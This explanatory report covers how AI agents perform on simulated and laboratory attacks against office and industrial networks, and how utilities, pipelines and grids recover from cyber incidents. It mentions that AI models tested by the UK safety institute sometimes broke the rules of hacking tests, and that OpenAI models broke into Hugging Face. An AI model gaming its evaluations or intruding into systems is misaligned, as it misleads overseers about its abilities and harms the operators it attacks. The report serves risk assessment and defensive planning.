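*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI limited them to 10 million or 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the office range, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps,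 and no run got past the third.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Progress was roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps. A model that averages 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 15 with 100 million should reach about 20 with a billion, if the pattern holds. The person running the model needs more money for this but no extra skill. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

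In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the office range. It failed on the industrial range, where it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May, Mythos Preview had completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and the office range in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the office range in 3 of 10 attempts. In an earlier test, it completed 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The difference between the two GPT-5.5 results could be due to chance.

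Models released about two months apart went from completing a few steps of the industrial range to completing all of them. The low averages in February made the models look further from finishing the range than they were. If one obstacle near the start blocks every model, the average stays low until a model gets past it, and the remaining steps may then be easier. Real intruders often face a similar obstacle. In Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, they had to get from office computers to the control network.

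The Astra models are so much better than Mythos Preview on office networks that they would very probably complete Cooling Tower more often. But AISI has published no result showing this, and three successes by one model are weak evidence about industrial equipment in general.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of just under threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI needs harder ones to measure further progress.

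### Real equipment in a laboratory

Cooling Tower is a simulation, so a model that completes it hasn't moved any physical equipment. In October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen published the results of a test that did include physical equipment, in a laboratory isolated from outside networks. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way around industrial systems they had not seen before and tried another approach when blocked. They got from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

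This test is the most direct public evidence that AI agents can take command of machinery. Claude never got that far in Monterrey, and people directed the attackers described in the August 2026 warning. Security specialists have long relied on intruders' unfamiliarity with industrial systems to slow them down, but in this test that gained the defenders only minutes.

These results call for caution because Booz Allen sells security services, and a test in which the models meet every objective can't show the limit of their ability. Moving a machine is also much easier than forcing a whole process into a dangerous state while safety systems and relief valves counteract the attack.

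### Attack plans on paper

Frenos, a company that sells security to industrial operators, tested only how well AI models could plan attacks. Its researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems, new research shows* (Sabin, 2026).

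According to the same article, three frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent of attempts. If both figures refer to complete plans, these can't be the three models behind the 90 per cent figure. Frenos may have put the best three in a separate, higher class, since Sabin also writes of "top-tier frontier models". But the company did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't check this or repeat the test. The 90 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about any particular model available today.

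A good plan is also only part of an attack, and it can fail when a controller behaves unexpectedly. The models received information about their targets, whereas the intruders in Ukraine spent months collecting theirs. ZionSiphon's developers had a plan of sorts too, but their malware looked for files that did not exist.

Harry Thomas, Frenos' chief technology officer, said that the study used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and that tools with more context and feedback could have improved their results. He also expects AI to have an advantage inside a real network, where it can study systems for long periods without getting tired.

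### What the ranges leave out

Every test simplifies, and some of the simplifications favour the attacker while others hold it back.

| What the ranges lack | Likely effect on the result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who watch and respond | Overstates success | A security team could cut the intruder off halfway |
| Penalties for raising alarms | Overstates success | Clumsy mistakes cost the model nothing |
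| A real physical process | Overstates command, but may understate disruption | The model doesn't have to learn how a particular plant reacts, but real equipment can also stop by accident |
| Operators who take back control | Overstates how long the effects would last | Nobody restarts the pump by hand or unplugs the network |
| Employees to deceive | Understates success | Many real intrusions begin with a deceptive email |
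| Outside help and unlimited budgets | Understates success | A real attacker could spend more, use better tools or have a person step in |

Zero Energy had automatic security software but no team watching it, so AISI can't tell whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or caused damage on a live network. This limitation probably matters most when judging the risk to large companies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team noticed and stopped them.

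Alias Robotics, which develops security software, has tested AI attackers against an automated defender that closed connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. Its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the setup. The company is promoting its own product, and such a wide range makes it hard to predict how any one network would fare. A utility would also have to be careful with such a defender, because it might close the connection operators use to control a pump.

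A range without defenders resembles a small waterworks fairly well, because a town like Braham is unlikely to have anyone watching its network at night. But the town does have an operator who would notice in the morning that the pump had stopped. AISI's ranges don't test whether a model could keep control against that operator, so they provide no direct evidence about seizure.

A failed attack has no consequences in a simulation, but real industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected messages, and Sabin points out that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential services. An AI that explores an unfamiliar plant by trial and error, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy, might stop a machine it was only trying to examine. Disruption would then be more likely than expected from the test scores, and harder to hide.

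The simulated network, Zero Energy, is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. An attacker therefore has fewer ways in, but also less to search through once inside. Many real utilities have messier networks that are much less well defended. Zero Energy's software was missing only the updates since September 2026, while some industrial controllers go without updates for years.

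AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking. Its results therefore overstate what most members of the public could do with these models and are closer to what a few approved users can do. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. What an AI could do on its own depends largely on whether the safeguards also work when nobody has asked for an attack. OpenAI says it strengthened GPT-6 Astra's protections against both misuse and misalignment.

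According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models that AISI checked for cheating sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests, which can make the models look more capable than they are.

*When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article on using AI for cyber defence, similarly warns that tests in synthetic environments give "a limited understanding of real-world use". AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than the range required. Both statements can be true, since the models may be more capable than the test could reveal and still do worse against a company that actively defends its network.

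### Three attempts at 30 per cent

Mythos Preview completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, which may sound reassuring. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, all three of three attempts fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.343 ≈ 0.66,

or about 66 per cent. With ten attempts it rises to 97 per cent.

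The 30 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The chance of at least one success in three attempts could therefore be anywhere between about 20 and 96 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent either. The same obstacle may stop an attacker every time, as the office part of Cooling Tower stopped Mythos Preview in April. Suppose a model can always break into three of ten utilities and never into the other seven, whose controls have no outside connection. If it picks a utility at random, it has a 30 per cent chance of success. Trying that utility three times leaves the chance at 30 per cent, whereas three independent attempts with the same odds would have a 66 per cent chance of at least one success.

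Failed logins may also alert staff, who can make later attempts less likely to succeed by changing passwords or disconnecting the site. But a capable agent learns from its failures, so its third attempt may be better than its first. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether anyone is monitoring the site.

When many utilities share the same setup, an attacker who can get into one can usually get into the rest, as with a fleet of inverters that share a server. If one contractor has set up the utilities in 40 towns identically, an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of finding a way into that setup has roughly a 30 per cent chance of getting into all 40. If the risks were independent, that chance would be practically zero.

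### How soon anyone can download the same abilities

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so once a company has released one, it can no longer ban users or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards. If such a model began to act on its own, its developer could not switch off the copies.

In mid-2026, leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open-weight model AISI tested. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks, and got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, on simulated networks. AISI considers the comparison on simulated networks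 weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model that could complete the industrial range would have been expected between August and November 2026. For the Astra models, the date would be in the first half of 2027. However, AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

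Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had planned to release its weights at the end of July, had not repeated that result. NIST found that it performed significantly worse on the 32-step office range than the models it was compared with. In a separate test, Kimi K3 failed in all 41 tries to write the most serious kind of exploit, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. In Frenos' study, however, the best foreign open-weight model produced a successful attack plan 36.2 per cent of the time, more often than the three models Frenos classed as frontier. The best American open-weight model did so only 5.2 per cent of the time.

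A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but a thousand runs with it would cost about $1,200, compared with $85,000 for Opus 4.6. An attacker searching for the one utility in a hundred that still uses a default password may do better with the cheaper, weaker model.

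## Running by hand and restarting: Norsk Hydro, Colonial Pipeline and the Iberian blackout

An attacker who can easily make a thousand attempts will probably get into something. The harm that follows depends on whether the owner can manage without the affected computers, as crews did in Ukraine in 2015 and in Minnesota in July 2026. Since 2019, an aluminium producer, a fuel pipeline, several airports and a telephone operator have also had to try this, with very different results. People attacked all four, and there is no public evidence that they used AI. The largest test of recovery was the blackout of April 2025, which involved no intruder as far as anyone knows, and after which Spain and Portugal had to restart their whole grid.

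### Aluminium from paper orders

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, is one of the world's largest aluminium producers. On the night of 18 to 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through its network and encrypted files on thousands of computers. The intruders had broken in about three months earlier. The company cut the connections between its sites, told staff to keep their computers off the network, and refused to pay for the decryption key.

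How much a plant could still produce depended on what it made. Hydro's smelters make much the same metal around the clock, and they kept up normal output with more manual work. They could not easily have stopped, because the metal in a smelting pot solidifies if the power is off for several hours. The extrusion plants press aluminium into window frames, car parts and other shapes to each customer's specifications, and the staff had lost access to the orders. Output there was about half of normal two days after the attack and 70 to 80 per cent after a week. The unit that makes building systems had almost stopped.

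Hydro's staff worked from paper, and at some plants retired colleagues came back to show them how. Office work was disrupted for longer. The company had trouble with invoices and accounts and postponed its quarterly results by more than a month. It estimated the cost at 550 to 650 million kroner for the first half of 2019, or roughly $65 million to $75 million.

The Hydro case is good evidence that a large manufacturer can work for weeks without most of its office computers. It is weaker evidence about how one would cope with an attack on operational technology, because the furnaces, the presses and the power supply still worked. Paper orders would have helped much less if someone had changed the controllers that regulate the current in the smelting pots.

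### A pipeline that its owner stopped

Colonial Pipeline's system, about 8,900 kilometres long, carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the US Gulf Coast to the New York area and supplies nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Shortly before five in the morning on 7 May 2021, an employee in the control room found a ransom note on a computer. Just over an hour later, the company had shut down the entire pipeline.

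The intruders had logged in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They encrypted office systems, but investigators found no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls. Colonial itself stopped the fuel, saying it wanted to keep the ransomware from spreading to the controls. Some press reports suggested that it was also worried about billing. That reason is also plausible, since Colonial mostly transports other companies' fuel and has to track whose batch is where.

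Staff ran parts of the system by hand. They opened some short branch lines and operated a section between North Carolina and Maryland while the fuel stored along it lasted. The main lines restarted on the evening of 12 May, after about five and a half days. Deliveries took several more days to return to normal, partly because fuel moves through the pipe at little more than walking pace.

Trucks could not have replaced the pipeline. It can carry about 2.5 million barrels a day and a road tanker holds about 200, so a full substitute would have needed

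2,500,000 ÷ 200 = 12,500 truckloads a day.

Stored fuel should have covered much of the gap in deliveries, but drivers ran it down by filling their tanks early. Suppose a town has 10,000 cars, each with a half-full 50-litre tank and each using 5 litres a day. Drivers normally buy 50,000 litres a day in total. If they all fill up on the same day, they buy 250,000 litres, which is five days' supply, and the filling stations are empty although the fuel is still in the town's cars. On 14 May, two days after the restart, nearly nine in ten stations in Washington, DC had no petrol.

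Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and US authorities later recovered most of the bitcoin. The decryption tool it got in return was so slow that the company also relied on its own backups.

A year later, the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed to fine Colonial nearly $1 million. It alleged that the company had not prepared properly for shutting down and restarting the pipeline manually, and that this had made the shortage worse. Even if that is true, a better manual plan might only have shortened the outage. Most of the case rested on inspections from 2020, before the attack, which suggests that the weakness was already visible in the company's paperwork.

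The case also shows that an AI could cut off a service without reaching its controls, just by leaving the owner unsure whether they were safe. Owners have less reason to shut everything down if they know exactly where the office network ends and the control network begins, and have practised separating the two.

### Check-in desks and a telephone network

Late on 19 September 2025, ransomware disabled software that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates, supplied by the American company Collins Aerospace. The attack disrupted airports including Brussels, Berlin and London Heathrow. Aircraft and air traffic control were not affected, and passengers who had checked in online and carried only hand luggage could often go straight to security. For the others, staff wrote boarding passes and luggage tags by hand or used spare laptops.

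This worked, but slowly. If an airport's desks are already full at peak times and each passenger now takes twice as long, the airport has to cancel about half its flights. On the Monday, Brussels asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of 276 departures. Berlin was still without the normal system more than a week after the attack. None of the airports could repair the software themselves, because they all depended on the same supplier, much as American towns depend on a shared contractor for their waterworks.

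Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, could not fall back on manual operation when intruders erased thousands of its virtual servers on 12 December 2023. The attack cut off about 24 million mobile customers. Ukraine's security service blamed Sandworm and said the intruders had been in the network since at least May. Kyivstar began restoring service the next evening and finished on 20 December. Its parent company estimated the lost revenue at about $95 million, mostly from compensating customers.

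A modern telephone network has to identify every phone, find the nearest mast and route each call within a second or so, for millions of people at once, which no number of switchboard staff could do. Ukrainian operators had an arrangement that let customers use each other's networks when one failed. It didn't help here, because a rival network can only accept a phone after the customer's own operator has confirmed that it is genuine, and the servers used for that check were gone. People could still buy a SIM card from another company.

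The failure also stopped some air-raid warning systems and payment terminals that used Kyivstar's network. In Lviv, the city could no longer switch its street lights remotely, so workers drove out and switched them by hand. Kyivstar's telephone network had no manual control, so its disruption lasted more than a week.

### How a dead grid starts again

Restarting a power grid takes more than closing the opened breakers, because most power stations need electricity before they can produce any. A gas or coal plant needs it to run pumps, fans and controls, and normally takes it from the grid. If the whole grid has lost power, operators have to restart it without outside electricity, which is called a black start.

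The first power usually comes from hydroelectric plants, which need very little power to start. Opening a gate lets water turn the turbine, and a battery or small diesel generator can supply the controls. The plant then energises a line to a larger power station, which uses the power to start its own machinery. Operators connect a few nearby customers at the same time, because generators don't run steadily with nothing to supply. This creates an island, a small working grid that isn't connected to any other.

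Islands are fragile while they are small. Connecting a district that needs 30 megawatts adds 30 per cent to the load on an island producing 100 megawatts, which may black it out again, but only about 0.1 per cent to the load on a 25,000-megawatt grid. The district may also need more power than it did before the blackout, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all start together. Operators therefore add customers in small blocks. When two islands are stable, operators match their frequency and timing and join them, which makes both less fragile and the next step quicker.

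Restarting a grid is much easier when a neighbouring grid is still running, because the neighbour can supply a stable frequency and plenty of power from the first minute.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a review by the British research centre UKERC, puts the number of people affected at nearly 60 million. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's summary of the findings, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and generators disconnecting in quick succession, and does not list a cyberattack among them.

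Manual control contributed to the Iberian blackout. Grid operators lower the voltage by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, and in Spain they switched these by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides. Operators could not connect the rest in time because the final collapse took less than half a minute. The experts want automation to replace such manual interventions, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Automation need not give an intruder another way in, since a device can measure the local voltage and switch a reactor without any outside connection.

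*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains how the two countries restarted differently. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts at its own plants. Portugal borders only Spain, which had also lost power, so it had to begin with two black start plants. The times below are in Spanish time and come from ENTSO-E (2025) and *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, the report of the Spanish government's official inquiry.

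| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapses |
| 12:44 | A line from France carries power into Spain again |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | The first Spanish customers reconnect, at Irun on the French border, using 31 megawatts |
| 14:34 | The Moroccan link trips, and operators have to restart the southern island |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
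| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | A line carries power from Spain to Portugal |
| 19:53 | The islands in Catalonia and the Basque Country join |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand is back |

Restoration started well in the first half hour but was slow for the next few hours. The 31 megawatts at Irun were only about 0.1 per cent of what Spain had been using before the collapse. By 15:30, Spain had eight black start islands running, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. Operators did most of the work of joining these islands between about 18:00 and 20:00. Half of demand was back ten or eleven hours after the collapse, since the Spanish inquiry gives both 22:30 and 23:32 as the time. Restoring the other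 half took only about eight more hours, because by then operators could add customers to a large, stable grid.

Small faults can delay a restart by hours. Shortly after 21:30, operators tried to connect another line to Portugal, but a faulty breaker at the Spanish end prevented it until 02:37. They already had other lines by then, but earlier in the day a single faulty breaker could have delayed the return of power to a whole region.

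Published recovery times range from about ten hours to more than eighteen, mainly because they measure different things. Once the transmission grid is fully restored, power is available at every large substation, but homes get it only when the local distribution company reconnects them. In Spain, the last customers waited about three hours longer.

If 60 million people were without power for roughly ten hours on average, the total was 600 million person-hours, about 175 times the estimate for the 2015 attack in Ukraine. No known intrusion has caused an outage close to that size.

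The Spanish energy regulator CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente* says that the recovery won recognition for its speed. Spain restored power far faster than the British standard requires. By the end of 2026, British grid companies must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

Conditions for recovery were also unusually good for a blackout of this size. It was a mild spring day, hardly any equipment had broken, the French grid was running, and the operators could trust their screens. After a successful attack, some of these conditions might be missing. If an intruder had erased the control software, crews would have had to go to the substations. If the intruder, human or AI, had still been in the network, one command could have blacked out an island that took four hours to build. Restoring the transmission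 grid in about sixteen hours is therefore close to a best case for a country like Spain.

### Telephones and batteries

Restarting a grid takes a lot of talking. The control room has to agree each step with power stations, distribution companies and neighbouring countries, and send crews wherever remote control has failed. If a restart needs 600 switching instructions and each takes three minutes to give, repeat back and confirm, a single dispatcher would be on the phone for

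600 × 3 ÷ 60 = 30 hours.

Five dispatchers could do it in six, if all the calls go through.

The public mobile network failed in two waves. TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience* reports that smaller Spanish sites with little battery power began to fail within 30 minutes, and larger ones failed after their four to six hours of reserve power ran out. After two hours, about 12 per cent of the worst-affected operator's users had no service, according to GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. At the peak, more than half of users in some Spanish regions had no signal.

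The larger masts were running out of power four to six hours after the collapse, between about half past four and half past six. Crews could have used them most in those hours, when Portugal was just getting its black start plants going and Spain was joining its first islands. Grid operators usually have their own communication lines, with reserve power that lasts longer, and use the public network only as a backup. But the Spanish regulator found communication problems on these lines too, between the grid operator and the distribution companies and between those companies and their own substations. It also raised the problem of keeping remote control working during a long power cut, since somebody has to drive to a substation once its batteries are empty.

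Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, compared Portuguese mobile operators during the Iberian blackout and found that strong backup power markedly reduced the outage for one, while service on another largely collapsed. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025) names MEO as an operator that had invested heavily in batteries. This is one of the few cases that allow a direct comparison of the value of a fallback, because the same blackout hit companies that had prepared differently.

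Portugal's communications regulator found that landline access to the emergency number was severely restricted during the blackout, although people could still reach it wherever at least one mobile network was working, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). Old copper telephones worked in a power cut because they took their power from the exchange, which had large batteries. Their replacements usually run through a router that stops as soon as the house loses power. Phone companies in many countries are retiring the copper lines, so households are losing a backup that needed no preparation.

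### Are the fallbacks wearing away?

There is little public data on how many utilities could still run by hand, so the argument that this ability is declining relies mostly on individual incidents and changes in equipment.

The best-documented problem is that workers who know how to run a plant by hand retire. Hydro had to ask former employees for help, and could do so because they were still alive, nearby and willing. In another ten years there may be nobody to ask. Regular drills can replace this lost experience, but plants may need more of them than managers expect. If a plant has five shift crews and holds one manual drill a month, each crew practises only once every five months. With one drill a year, each crew would practise once every five years, and some of its members would leave between drills.

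Some newer equipment has no useful hand control. A person can start a simple pump motor on the spot, but many modern pumps have an electronic drive that varies their speed. If an attacker locks or erases the drive, the motor may not run unless the plant has a separate bypass. This is less of a problem at substations, because grid breakers normally keep a mechanical control. Distance is more often the problem there, since crews can't quickly reach thousands of unstaffed sites.

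Some of the power stations that can black start a grid are closing. In 2018, a joint review by the US energy regulator FERC and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the utilities it examined still had enough black start plants, though some had lost several to retirement. Large batteries may make up for these losses if their inverters can set a grid's frequency themselves instead of following an existing one. A country could then have more places to restart its grid from than before, though they would be digitally controlled.

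Black start plants can also fail when they are needed. Both of Portugal's failed at first, and heise online reports that some of the units meant to start without outside power did not. If each plant has an 80 per cent chance of starting and failures are independent, two plants will both fail in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases, and three will all fail in under 1 per cent. Failures are not independent if the plants share a design fault, a fuel supplier or a control system that the same intruder can reach.

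In a 2017 review, FERC and NERC asked a group of utilities whether they could restart without their supervisory control systems. The utilities expected that they could, but more slowly, because they would have to post staff at substations and pass readings and instructions by voice. This is only partly reassuring, because the review was a planning exercise with volunteers, who were probably better prepared than average, and their plans depended on working telephones.

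When several systems fail at once, the fallbacks also compete for the same people and supplies. A waterworks needs its operators if it loses its controls, and a generator and fuel if it loses power. In a regional attack during a blackout, waterworks would need all of these on the same day, and their suppliers' phones might be dead. Hydro and Colonial each had their country's full attention while they recovered. No one has yet had to recover from a large attack on power, communications and fuel together, and an AI that could work on many targets in parallel would make such an attack easier to attempt.

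Some evidence suggests that manual skills have not declined everywhere. The Minnesota utilities kept the water running in July 2026, and Spain and Portugal restarted a large, heavily automated grid in less than a day. Staff seem to remain good at jobs they still do by hand fairly often because of storms or ordinary faults.

### Practising being cut off

Government advice has changed accordingly. In May 2025, CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies told infrastructure operators to maintain and practise the ability to run their equipment manually, and to test their backups and standby systems routinely. A year later, CISA launched a larger initiative, CI Fortify. It asks operators to prepare for a conflict in which attackers target control networks while communications are also failing, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations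 for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

CI Fortify has two parts, isolation and recovery. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes isolation as deliberately disconnecting from outside companies and managing without reliable internet, telephones or suppliers. Recovery means repairing damaged systems while still cut off. In case isolation fails, operators should document their systems, back up critical files, and practise replacing components or changing to manual operation. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* says CISA wants operators to be able to deliver essential services for weeks or months while cut off.

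The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) summarises the purpose of isolation as ensuring that services could continue during an emergency "rather than completely shutting down". Colonial could not do this in 2021. If it had been able to cut the pipeline's controls off from the office network with confidence, it might have kept pumping and sorted out billing later.

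On 28 July 2026, just after the attacks in Minnesota, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partners published more detailed guidance. CISA (2026) says operators should map their critical equipment and its connections, build points where they can separate networks, and write and regularly test plans for isolating the system in stages. The agencies prefer physical isolation, but the guidance includes temporary measures for operators who can't disconnect physically. According to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), the agencies also ask operators to identify their critical customers. A water company would then know in advance, for example, which hospital to supply first.

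The stages matter because complete isolation is expensive and for some operators impossible. A small waterworks can unplug its modem and send someone to read the gauges, but a grid operator that cut every outside link could no longer monitor the wind farms and solar plants it has to balance. It would do better to disconnect its office network and suppliers first and its power stations last.

Isolation makes a system much harder to seize, but it doesn't stop malicious software that is already inside, as at Natanz. To remove it, staff need clean backups and the skill to install them without the supplier's help. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA asks operators to share the guidance with their suppliers and contractors, because many utilities don't know how much they depend on these firms.

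It is too early to tell whether CI Fortify has improved anything. The evidence supporting it comes from earlier incidents. Ukrainian distribution companies worked without automation for almost a year after 2015, so months of disconnected operation are possible for a company with enough staff. Braham isolated its controls and was pumping again within hours.

Exercises provide some evidence too, though most are discussions. In GridEx, which the North American electricity industry's E-ISAC runs every two years, thousands of participants work through a simulated attack on the grid. This can reveal that two companies were counting on the same spare transformer, or that people don't have the right phone numbers, but not whether a breaker will close. A more realistic exercise took place in November 2018 on Plum Island, off New York, where DARPA had engineers restart a small isolated grid while a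 team of hackers attacked it. The engineers could not assume that a section would stay on once they had restored it. A persistent AI would pose the same problem, which Spain and Portugal did not face when they restored power after their blackout.

Regular tests are the obvious remedy for real equipment. European rules already require grid operators to test their emergency equipment periodically and to review their restoration plans at least every five years, but Portugal's failed first attempts suggest that this was not enough. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the measures in the panel's final report include compulsory black start tests every three years, or after significant changes to a plant's voltage control or protection. Spain has ordered a special inspection of everyone who takes part in restoring the grid and is preparing rules to pay power stations for being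 ready to start on their own. A plant may use its black start equipment once in twenty years, so an unpaid owner has little reason to keep it working. Portugal's grid company, REN, says that most of the panel's measures are already in place or under way there, according to Lusa's *Iberia power blackout probe recommendations being implemented* (2026), but REN is judging its own work and a test would be more convincing.

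### Keeping a control that no one can hack

After the Ukrainian blackouts, some specialists proposed backup controls that nobody can reprogram. The US Congress took up the idea in December 2019, when it passed a law that set up a pilot programme to study analogue and other non-digital controls for the energy sector. Such controls work on the same principle as the relief valves and mechanical trips that protect dangerous plants, but they keep a service running instead of stopping it.

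Such a control can be simple. A switch on a pump's cabinet can physically disconnect the networked controller and connect an ordinary starter, so that someone at the cabinet can run the pump at full speed. The switch has to be hardware, because if "manual" is only a setting in the controller's program, an intruder can change it back. A float in the tank can stop the pump when the tank is full, so the operator doesn't have to watch it all night.

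The pump would waste energy and the pressure would be less even, so this is unsuitable for everyday use at a waterworks. It also wouldn't help Kyivstar, a fleet of solar inverters or anything else whose basic function is digital. For those, the equivalent of a hand control is a second system that shares no software, suppliers or passwords with the first. Such a system costs far more than a switch.

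## Volt Typhoon and the question of keeping control

Manual controls and spare systems help only once someone knows there is an intruder. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government and its allies link to the Chinese state, has broken into American utilities' networks and stayed there, in some cases for years, without disrupting the equipment. Public accounts describe human hackers and do not mention AI, but they are still the best evidence of how long any intruder can stay in a utility's network unnoticed.

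### Five years without touching a switch

Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance first described the group publicly in May 2023. In February 2024, US and allied agencies published a fuller warning, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They reported that the group had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. This means the intrusions began by early 2019, although *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021.

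Most of this access was to office computers. In some cases the intruders had passwords that would also have let them into operational technology, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. The agencies describe no case in which the group changed how equipment operated. Once inside, the group mostly explored the networks and returned from time to time to check that it still had access.

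The best-documented of about 200 known victims is the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, its general manager, Nick Lawler, took a call from a man who said he was from the FBI and asked him to click on a link. Lawler suspected a scam, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents utilities like his. Federal agents came to his office the following Monday.

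The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* reported that investigators traced the intrusion back to February. Only 289 days passed between 1 February and the FBI's call, so accounts often overstate slightly when they say the intruders went unnoticed for more than 300 days. The higher figure probably includes the month after the call, when federal officials watched the intruders with Lawler's permission before removing them.

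The utility learned of the intruders from the FBI. It had started installing sensors on its control network a month or two earlier, and these helped confirm where the intruders had been. Littleton then rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help, and its customers never lost service.

It is less clear what kept the intruders away from the pumps and switches. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article, credits the separation between the office and control networks. But Lawler described a flat network, in which an administrator's password gave access to everything, and Dragos, which supplied the sensors, lists mixed office and control traffic among the utility's problems. Lawler and Dragos were closer to the events, and if they are right, the intruders may have stopped because they had no reason to go further yet.

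The Volt Typhoon hackers took data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine had spent months studying the same kind of local detail.

### Spying, sabotage or a warning

The US agencies have "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. In CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*, Tim Haugh, who led the National Security Agency until 2025, argued that Littleton had no economic or intelligence value. The only reason he could see for targeting it was to distract the United States at home during a conflict in the Pacific.

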